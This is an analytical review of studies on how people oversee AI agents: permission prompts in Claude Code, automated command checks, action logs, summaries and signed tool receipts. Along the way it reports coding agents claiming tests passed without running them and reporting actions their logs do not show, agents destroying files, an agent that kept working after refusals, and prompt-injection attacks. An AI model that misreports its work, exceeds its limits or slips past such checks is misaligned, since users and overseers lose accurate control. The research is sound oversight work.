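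Participants also wanted more warnings. When asked which protections agents should have, 61% chose real-time warnings about risky output and 56% chose periodic reminders. Fewer (32%) chose keeping data and permissions separate between apps, which users never see but which works without their attention.

Blanchard and colleagues point out that organisations that post disclaimers often also advertise their AI as reliable, which invites people to treat its answers as already checked. They see more promise in describing where a particular AI tends to fail than in general warnings such as "AI can make mistakes". In one study they review, descriptions of an AI's typical failures helped people find errors in three kinds of task. A user who knew that her assistant often confused two suppliers, for instance, would know to look for that error.

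### Learning from a simulated attack

Li and colleagues also propose using HAT-Lab for training, as a "security flight simulator" in which people can fall for an attack without being harmed. More than 90% of the participants who noticed an attack with the reminder or the alert said they would be more cautious with agents in future. Some who had begun with general worries about privacy could now name a specific danger, such as data leaking when an agent passes it from one tool to another.

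The idea has an advantage over a written warning because it shows people what a compromised agent looks like while they are busy with something else. It might make them better at spotting a problem as well as more suspicious in general. But the 90% comes from people who noticed an attack and were already more wary of AI, while those who noticed nothing need the training most. The researchers also recorded only participants' intentions, minutes after the tasks and after questions that had revealed the attacks. A fair test would train a randomly chosen group, then test everyone a few weeks later, when they no longer expected an attack, using both compromised and uncompromised agents. Including uncompromised agents would show whether the training had taught people to recognise an attack or only to distrust every agent.

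## Do people read the permission prompts they approve?

An agent that shows a permission prompt waits for an answer, but the user can answer without reading the prompt. The best records of how people answer come from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, usually with all the programmer's access rights. Anthropic's Claude Code is one of the most widely used. In its Manual mode, it shows the user most commands and waits for approval before running them.

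### Approvals in Claude Code

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company published the figure in August, when it announced that an automated check by a second AI model would replace most prompts for many customers. When Claude Code instead asks users to approve a plan for a job, they reject it 39% of the time.

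Many commands run without a prompt because users have written allow-rules, which stop Claude Code from asking about certain kinds of command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Some allow-rules cover only a single tool, such as a code formatter, while others allow almost anything. Anthropic found that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. Allowing any Python program is nearly as broad as allowing any shell command, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic does not specify whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. The share of all users with a very broad rule could therefore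 be about 48% or about 24%.

In addition, 62% of users had either switched prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. Automatic approval becomes more common with experience, rising from about 20% of sessions for new users, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an earlier Anthropic study. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual, so people who no longer answer prompts may still be supervising.

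### Why a careful user would also approve most prompts

Many users may well click through prompts by reflex, as Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate, but careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Suppose an agent asks permission to run 1,000 commands, five of which would do damage. One user reads every prompt and refuses those five, plus another 25 because she wants the work done differently. Another user approves the five without noticing the danger, but refuses 30 harmless commands because she dislikes the agent's approach. Both approve 97% of prompts, but the first user's unsafe approval rate (the share of harmful actions a reviewer approves) is zero and the second's is 100%.

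In March, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reported an approval rate of 93%. The rise to 97% is also ambiguous, because users may have become less careful or the agent may have started to propose fewer bad commands.

The contrast with plans is more suggestive, because it shows that users do reject some of the agent's requests. But users would probably reject more plans than commands even if they read both with equal care. A plan may contain a dozen choices, and the user can reject it over any one of them, whereas a command that lists the files in a folder gives her little to disagree with.

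Although users rejected 39% of plans, they may not have judged the rest independently. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked on a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, and the researchers randomly assigned which options the agent favoured. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time.

### One dangerous command in each session

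To measure attention directly, researchers have to show people prompts that the researchers know are harmful. Anthropic did this in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of them (89%).

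Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The check performed equally well throughout the session. Habituation could explain the testers' decline, but so could a long run of prompts in which nothing was wrong.

However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly would have reached more of them, and might have missed the command whenever it appeared. If the decline is real, the 5% figure may be closer to everyday use than the average is, since Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day.

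### What a person adds to the automated check

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked six that the check allowed. The other overlap counts can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

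Requiring approval from both the check and the tester before a command could run would have blocked 943 commands, a detection rate of 89.6%. The check alone detected 89.0%, and the tester alone detected 13.6%.

The person adds so little partly because testers did worst on the commands that the check missed. They caught six of those 116 commands (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that the check caught (15%). If the two layers had failed independently, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, and about 100 commands would have got past both layers instead of the actual 110.

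If all the commands were different, chance alone would produce a shortfall this large less than one time in a hundred. Anthropic has not published the commands or said how many different ones there were. If the vendor reused a small set, one or two innocent-looking commands could account for most of the overlap. In either case, the most likely explanation is that some dangerous commands are hard for both people and software to recognise.

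For these testers, the relevant value of *u* in the earlier formula for the remaining risk is therefore about 5%, not 13.6%. This estimate is based on only six catches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

The testers also answered prompts for commands that no software had screened first. A user who knows that software has already screened a command might look at it even less carefully. But she would also see far fewer prompts, and the testers did better when they had seen few.

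### How much weight the tester study can bear

Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and the change also lets the agent work longer without interruption. The software developer Simon Willison responded the next day in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's. He accepted that constant prompts wear people out but pointed to the 11% of commands that the check missed. He also asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode had stopped every prompt injection in an outside evaluation.

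The testers were not working in their own code and had nothing to lose. In the online banking study, people playing a role ignored the final warning far more often than people using their own accounts. Developers working on their own projects may likewise catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. A tester could have read and understood the command, then approved it because deleting files in a practice environment harms nobody. Knowing they were in an evaluation may have made testers more careful, but it could also have made them feel safe, as many participants in the certificate warning experiment did.

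It is also unclear how much the testers knew about commands. Anthropic's article describes them as professional testers, while the chart caption that Willison quotes calls them developers. Someone who rarely uses a command line might read a command in full and not realise that it is destructive.

The most serious gap in this study is that Anthropic doesn't report how often the check or the testers wrongly blocked harmless commands. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100% but would have been unusable. In March, Anthropic had published some figures for an earlier version of the check. That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the employee wanted.

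An independent test produced much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and two other coding agents maintenance tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Claude Code's check blocked 11 of the 24 actions that went beyond the task (46%) and 19 of the 52 that were within it (37%), a difference that chance could easily produce.

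Anthropic's testers saw commands that were clearly dangerous in themselves, whereas 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions that the three agents proposed in the maintenance tasks were wrong because of limits the user had never stated. In one case, the user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying that only their own files should go, and the check approved the deletion of someone else's.

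Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to the requests and submitted the same actions again. Claude Code's check missed 8% of the bad actions and wrongly blocked 2% of the good ones, compared with 67% and 42% when they resubmitted the original requests. The 89% figure therefore applies to commands that are dangerous whatever the user wanted. When the danger depends on what the user wanted, the user may know something the check does not, but that helps only if the prompt shows whose files are involved and the user reads it.

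### A study in which people refused more

People do not always perform as badly as Anthropic's testers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans who worked outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the user's instructions.

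Thirty-four of the participants had to approve or refuse every action. They refused about 60% of the unrequested actions (142 of 238 prompts) and approved 94% of the actions the job required, so they were not refusing at random.

Several things made their task easier. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount or recipient. The session took about 11 minutes on average, too short for participants to get very used to the prompts. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, so participants never saw a long run of harmless prompts. The study does not show how much each of these mattered. In another group, a model had already approved eight of the required actions, so seven of the ten remaining prompts were for unrequested actions. People in that group approved 46% of the seven, compared with 40% among those who saw every prompt. The difference is small enough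 to be chance, but it gives no sign that screening out harmless prompts makes people stricter.

Some of the approvals may also have been reasonable. Of those who saw every prompt, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. But even in conditions that favoured attention, 35% let it read private messages and 35% let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

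### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use of Claude Code in May and June 2026. It examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database.

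This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but users were not randomly assigned to a mode. People who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier, which would increase harm in manual sessions even if they read every prompt.

The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. For example, if each mode had 63 sessions with serious harm, but the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 automatic ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic does not give the number of sessions in either group.

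Allow-rules further complicate the comparison. In a manual session, a command covered by an allow-rule runs without a prompt, so some of the harm may have come from commands that nobody saw. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules and sends those commands to the check. Some of its advantage could therefore come from suspending bad rules rather than correcting bad approvals. The gap between the modes held at every severity level that Anthropic tested, so it does not depend on the company's threshold for serious harm, but this does not resolve any of these objections.

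Anthropic compares the check with typical users and does not claim that it outperforms a careful user. In March it wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Fewer people now see the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode by default in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code.

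### Prompts that do not reveal the danger

Someone who reads a prompt carefully may still be unable to tell what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that destroyed, altered or leaked files, or could have done so. "YOLO mode" is a nickname for running an agent with no prompts. The reports covered 13 products between February 2024 and March 2026, and most came from public bug trackers.

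Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review were a cause in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, so careful reading could not have helped. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. Six reports involved both problems. The researchers had no category for users who approved an understandable prompt without reading it, and few people would admit to that in a public bug report, so the counts don't measure how often careless approval causes harm.

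The reports also can't show how much switching off prompts adds to the danger. Automatic approval appears in 28% of them, and 25% of Claude Code sessions start without prompts, but the similar figures don't establish that sessions without prompts go wrong about as often as others. Eighty-three of the reports describe a weakness that had caused no known harm, and someone reporting a lost folder may not mention which settings were on. Users may also switch prompts off mainly for work they consider safe.

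A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine because many projects have a setup script with that name, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains, which the prompt does not show. In another example, a project depends on a malicious package. When the user approves an ordinary build command, the package reads the key she uses to log in to other computers. Willison describes a similar attack, in which a package's instructions tell the agent to download model files with a tool that steals data.

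Some prompts contain too much text. When the researchers asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to replace one word in a file, its permission prompt showed a short program that checked whether the file existed, made the change and then searched for the result. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about that editing command, which would have allowed similar edits to any file.

Reading such a prompt is a poor way to verify the action, because the prompt alone has almost no chance of revealing a problem in the setup script. To check the script, a user would have to open it and follow what it does, which takes far longer than the few seconds a prompt seems to require. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) attempts to solve this with redesigned screens that show an action's consequences.

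Frustration with safeguards can also lead people to turn them off for longer than necessary. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

### What programmers say they read

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Almost half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. One third said they had become less careful over time. Asked separately, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, so the answers depend a good deal on the wording.

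These answers are hard to reconcile with the tester study. If 47.7% of people read prompts carefully, and only half of those readers recognised a clearly dangerous command, they alone would block about 24% of such commands, but Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6%. The practitioners may overestimate how carefully they read, as people did when surveys asked whether they opened an AI's sources. They may also be more careful at work than testers are in a practice environment. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and online communities and did not observe anyone's decisions, so their survey can't show whether either explanation is right.

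Many practitioners said they neither read everything nor ignore everything. About 77% check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully than others, and 64% look more closely at requests they did not expect. This is a sensible way to use limited attention. One interviewee noticed a request to delete an entire C drive, the main disk on most Windows computers.

The strategy fails when a dangerous request looks routine, as the setup script does. Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were also more willing to grant read-only access, but an agent that can read a password may be able to leak it. Leaked secrets made up 17% of the harm that Zhong and colleagues classified by type. Most practitioners recognise this risk in principle, since 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

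Time pressure and the number of requests also affect how people answer. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using a fast agent. Another had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. A product that learned from past clicks could approve similar actions without asking, based on a tired user's habit rather than her considered wishes.

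Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging a program. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and he could not tell whether its new approach respected the limits he had tried to set.

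## Can people find an agent's errors by watching it or reading its log?

A user who has switched off permission prompts can still watch the agent work or read its action log afterwards. Either way, she might catch errors that no single prompt would reveal, such as a wrong price that the agent used in a later calculation. She will usually read the log too late to stop an action, so it helps most when she can undo the action or has not yet relied on the answer.

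### What an action log contains

Magentic-UI, the Microsoft Research web agent whose log links each action to a screenshot, also shows the plan behind the actions. If a user asks how much her family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, the log starts with a plan that she can edit before the work begins. Each action then appears under a step of the plan, and she can collapse a step to see a short summary instead of its actions. The log ends with a "Final Answer" that includes a summary of the process.

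The model writes the descriptions and summaries, but the screenshots come from the browser, so the text and screenshots can disagree. A user who reads only the text will not notice when they do.

### Errors in front of the user

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as people might when delegating work to save time. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again.

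The person and the agent together got one of nine attempts wrong when they added a pizza to an online shopping cart, five of ten wrong when they listed the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and ten of twelve wrong on the aquarium question. Of the other five recipe lists, only one was correct. Three were incomplete but reasonable, and in the last case the participant noticed an error and accepted it.

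These counts show how many errors got through but not how many people caught, because the agent was not tested on its own. The aquarium task is more informative. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three worked out the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

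In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the browser showed only two. Tool receipts are meant to expose this kind of error.

Some participants had doubts but did not act on them. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said "I'm just gonna trust it".

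### Three ways to shorten a log

Participants complained that the log was wordy and repetitive. For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand, each linked to highlighted screenshots:

- **Flowchart:** boxes for the main actions, with arrows showing their order.
- **Citation:** a short text justifying the answer, with underlined phrases that open the evidence.
- **Specification:** a checklist of requirements the answer must meet, then a list of assumptions the agent made, for example that the family does not want guest passes.

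Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, looked at finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could still open the full log.

| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

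The flowchart probably did worst because it shows the steps the agent took, which can look sensible even when one of them has gone wrong. A flowchart of the aquarium task might show the agent opening the ticket page, reading the prices and doing the sum, with no sign that one price was a guess. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the process seemed reasonable. The specification instead lets people check the result against each requirement, and it lists the agent's guesses as assumptions. Two participants found errors by reading these assumptions.

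The ranking is tentative because each summary came with its own three tasks, and some may have been harder than others. The figures for wrong answers represent 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Even if the tasks were equally hard, a gap as large as 9 to 15 would occur by chance about one time in ten. People with the specification also spent longer and consulted the full log more often, so they may simply have checked more carefully.

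The researchers based the checklist on the agent's log, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed it as met. A real product would probably have the same weakness.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the full log and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong, using this design for four and the original log for the other four.

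The researchers report their results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much individual results vary:

*g* = *J* × (*M*<sub>new</sub> − *M*<sub>old</sub>) / *s*.

Here the two *M*s are the averages for the two designs, *s* is the standard deviation, and *J* is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for overestimating the effect in small samples. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new design and 271 with the old one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds and *J* was about 0.97, which gives a *g* of about −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

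| Outcome | Original log | New design | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when an error was found | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when an error was missed (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Twelve people are too few to settle any of these questions. The interval for time includes zero, so the data are consistent with anything from a large saving to a slight slowdown. For accuracy, they are consistent with anything from moderate harm to a large benefit. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero and is probably too narrow, because it treats the missed errors as independent although some came from the same people.

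The small gain in accuracy came from accepting more right answers, not from finding more errors. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77%) with the new design and 35 (73%) with the original log. The published averages imply that they found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either design, and that they rejected two right answers with the original log and none with the new one. They missed 11 errors with each design, but with the new one they felt surer that the answer was correct.

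Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, found a similar pattern with a different tool. Their interface picks out the web pages an agent relied on and shows them live, with the agent's filters and searches still applied. Fourteen people used it for half of their tasks and an ordinary display with source links and a log for the rest. When they reached the right answer, they took 130 seconds on average with the new interface and 168 with the ordinary one. Their average confidence across all tasks was also higher with the new interface, at 6.1 out of 7 compared with 4.8. When the agent was wrong, they corrected it in 19 of 28 cases with the new interface and 17 of 28 with the ordinary one. This difference is far too small to show an improvement, but the gains in speed and confidence are more believable now that two separate teams have found them.

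### Checks that miss the error

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 36 people checked a coding agent's work. Each person completed six short programming tasks. In two of them, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the error in 28 of 71 cases (39%), although they did more than run the supplied tests in 65 of the 71. In 79% of the cases where they missed the error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

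Many of the extra checks could not have exposed the error. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its code might reveal nothing. Participants ran general checks like these in 23 cases. In 35 others, they produced evidence of the error, but in five of those they did not recognise what it meant, and in four more they recognised the error but failed to fix it.

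Most participants attempted verification, in the terms used by Blanchard and colleagues, and fewer than half succeeded. Programming skill seemed to help, but the groups were small. The six beginners fixed 17% of the errors, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Participants who fixed an error spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it, but some of that time presumably went on the repair.

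Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the 39% is not a general rate. Success also rose from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. One participant said they had started to suspect a trap, and others may have too.

Obvious failures also seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came directly after a task in which the tests had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when the agent did one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

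### The full log or a summary

An agent's full log is often too long for a user to read, but a summary may leave out the error. Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,177 steps from 96 runs by web agents and found that only 25% mattered for tracing or verifying the answer. The rest were mostly scrolling, loading pages and failed attempts.

Coding logs are much longer. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed thousands of real sessions with coding agents. The median session contained 59 actions, while the agent's closing report contained a median of four claims about its work. At five seconds per action, reading the whole log takes about five minutes, which costs $1.20 at the hourly rate Herley used. Suppose that one session in 100 contains an error and that a full reading finds half of them. Reading every log then saves money only if the average error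 costs more than about $240.

A summary takes less time to read, but it limits how many errors even a perfect reader can find. If it omits the evidence for 40% of errors, someone who reads only the summary can catch at most 60% of them. The software Zhang and colleagues used to select pages was fairly accurate, but it omitted about 29 of the 211 pages that human annotators had marked as evidence.

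Coding agents' closing reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. This figure understates what the reports covered, because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. "I updated the tests" would count as one action even if it covered 20 edits. Many of the omitted actions were also probably routine.

Agents also report actions that their logs do not show, which is a more serious problem. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to a shared repository, but its log contained no such command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action for 63. Simple matching rules could not settle these 99 claims, so the share among all claims is probably lower. A language model that judged the same claims accepted 37 of the 63, which suggests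 that asking another model to verify a summary can falsely reassure people.

When an agent departed from its plan, its report often resembled the plan more closely than what the agent had done. Reports usually matched the agent's actions when it followed the plan. A user who compares the report with the plan may therefore find that they agree in the cases where she most needs to check the log. Some of this pattern could come from the method, which uses software to sort plans, reports and logs into six broad types of action. If the software misclassified part of a log, the agent would appear both to have departed from its plan and to have misreported its work.

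Even a complete and accurate log may not show what the agent failed to do. In most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent had not scrolled down to the site's appetizer section. A reader checking the log would have to think of that missing step herself. One participant in the third Magentic-UI study said they had to trust that the agent's search was complete because they could check only "certain facts".

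These were all ordinary mistakes. An attacker could make the record even less useful by deleting evidence, as the compromised email agent did in Li and colleagues' experiment.

### How often people open a log

No published study from 2026 appears to measure how often people open an agent's log when nobody has asked them to check its work. The closest figures come from laboratory studies where checking was the task. In the second Magentic-UI study, only half of the participants used the text log. With the live-page interface, participants who reached the right answer went to the full log first in two of 46 cases (4.3%) and started with the selected pages in the rest. The selected pages made the log less necessary, so this figure is weak evidence about products that offer only a log. Participants also knew that researchers were watching, which probably made them check more than they would at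 home.

### Watching the agent work

Someone who watches an agent live can stop it before it causes harm. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* by building 16 websites, each with one "dark pattern", a design that steers people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box to share personal data or an extra item slipped into the shopping cart.

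Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's web agent Operator on eight others. The supervision was simulated with a recording of the agent. Participants let the recording play to approve what they saw, and could pause it or skip the rest if they disagreed.

People avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising an agent, averaged over the 16 designs. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows higher avoidance in ten, no difference in four and lower avoidance in two. Each percentage in the table comes from about 11 people, so the differences for single designs are unreliable.

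The comparison also doesn't show what the supervisor contributed, because it is between people with an agent and people without one. In an earlier test on the same sites without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Splitting the comparison's results into these two groups of designs suggests that much of the protection came from the agent.

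| What Operator did without a supervisor | Avoidance by people alone | Avoidance by people supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided the design (11 designs) | 90% | 98% |
| Stopped to ask the user (5 designs) | 33% | 54% |

If the recordings showed the same behaviour as the earlier test, people had little left to catch in the first group. In the second group, where the outcome depended on them, they still fell for the manipulation almost half the time. They did better than people working alone, perhaps because the agent's pause drew attention to the decision. When supervisors prevented a manipulation, they often did so by ending the task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Ending the task avoids the harm even if the user doesn't recognise it, but leaves the job unfinished.

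Supervision also narrowed people's attention. Several supervisors looked only at the product the agent had selected, and one said "I did not even see other ones". Supervisors reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% for people working alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of this inattention was harmless, because a false claim about a product nobody is buying does no damage. But it also led people to accept choices they would not have made themselves. One participant approved the agent's choice of trash bags and realised only on revisiting the site that they might be too small.

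The split screen, which showed the agent's plan in one panel and its actions in the other, made watching harder. Eight participants described switching between the panels and often missing actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which took effort they could have spent examining the website. The evidence for this extra effort comes from interviews, so the amount is unknown.

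Supervision may do more good before the agent starts. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people use four forms of oversight on live websites. The form of oversight affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected whether they corrected those actions once they were visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people did not improve as much at stopping the ones that remained.

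In interviews reported in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers described configuring agents to prevent particular mistakes and revising plans before any work began. A plan is much shorter than a log, and the user reads it while she can still change the outcome. But a plan cannot show errors that arise during the task, such as the agent failing to find a youth price.

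## What does a tool receipt prove, and how can a true signal mislead?

Tool receipts such as Basu's are meant to expose false reports, like a coding agent's claim that all tests passed when it never ran them. How much they protect the user depends on which claims a receipt can confirm or refute, who signs it, and how the user interprets the label on the answer.

### How the software makes and checks a receipt

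Receipts rely on two standard cryptographic techniques. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and any change to the data produces a different code. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so it shows who made a record and that nobody has altered it since.

When a user asks for messages from Alice, Basu's system works as follows:

1. The model writes a request that names the email search tool and its inputs.
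2. The runtime, the ordinary software around the model, runs the search.
3. The runtime writes a receipt with the tool's name, a hash of the inputs, a hash of the raw output, the number of results and the time. It also copies a few facts from the output, such as senders and subject lines.
4. The runtime signs the receipt with a key the model cannot access. It gives the model the search results and the receipt's identification number.
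5. The model writes its answer. It tags each factual claim with a receipt number and a category, such as "returned by the tool", "inference" or "nothing found".
6. Software looks up each receipt, checks the signature, compares the claim with the recorded number and facts, and labels the answer for the user.

An invented search has no receipt, and an answer that reports five emails when the search returned three contradicts the record. The check adds less than 15 milliseconds to each response. The model has to add the tags itself, though, and Basu found them in about 92% of Claude's responses and 85% of those from open-weight models. The software treats an answer without tags as unsupported, even if it is correct.

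The signature has two weaknesses. It uses HMAC, a method in which the same key creates and checks signatures. Anyone who can check a receipt can therefore forge one, so the user has to leave the checking to the runtime. The signature formula in the paper also leaves out the number of results, although according to the text, changing that number would invalidate the signature. Someone who could edit the stored receipts might change a 3 to a 5 unnoticed, unless the software recounted the results in the original output. The model cannot edit the receipts, so this matters only if someone has broken into the system or runs it dishonestly.

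### Three emails from Alice

Suppose the agent reports, "You have three emails from Alice about the deadline." The receipt proves only part of this sentence.

| Part of the claim | What the receipt shows |
|---|---|
| A search took place | Settled by the signed record |
| It returned three emails | Settled by the recorded number |
| They are from Alice | The sender field contains her name |
| They are about the deadline | Subject lines may mention it, but the rest is the model's reading |
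| These are all the emails she sent | Not settled |

A sender's name is weak evidence of who sent an email because anyone can write "Alice" in that field. If the model infers the topic from the text of the emails, Basu's software checks that the emails exist but not whether the inference is right.

The last row matters most to a user who wants to be sure she hasn't missed anything. The agent may have searched her work account when Alice writes to her personal one, or searched only unread messages. The receipt includes a hash of the search inputs, but nobody can read the inputs from a hash, so the user would need the original request to find out which mailbox the agent searched.

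Reports that nothing was found have the same gap. The software confirms such a report if the search returned no results. An agent that looks for security alerts in the wrong folder will find none, and its statement that there are no alerts will match the receipt.

### A benchmark of planted errors

Basu tested the system on 1,800 prepared answers in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained a planted error, with 200 errors of each type.

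| Planted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never took place | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact, such as a different sender | 89.1% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as something the tool returned | 82.3% |
| A web source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The system wrongly flagged 4% of the correct answers. Of the claims labelled "Fully Verified", 98.7% were correct.

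The paper's overall detection rate of 91% does not match its figures for the six types. The types were equally common, so the overall rate should be their average, about 87%. The software also missed about 6% of the invented tool calls, which is surprising because a search for a receipt that does not exist should always fail. It may not always have recognised that a sentence referred to a tool call.

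A benchmark of planted errors cannot show how often agents make such errors, or whether their real errors look similar. The planted errors also suit the method, because almost all contradict something a receipt records, and none involved a search of the wrong mailbox.

The 98.7% figure therefore applies only to a similar mix of errors. Basu attributes most of the remaining 1.3% to tools that returned wrong data, which a receipt cannot reveal. An attacker would aim for these cases. If an attacker controls a tool's data, the agent can accurately repeat false information and the user will still see "Fully Verified".

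False alarms would also be a bigger problem in ordinary use than in a test where two thirds of the answers are wrong. If only 10 of 1,000 answers contained an error, then at the paper's overall rates the software would flag about nine of those 10 and about 40 correct answers.

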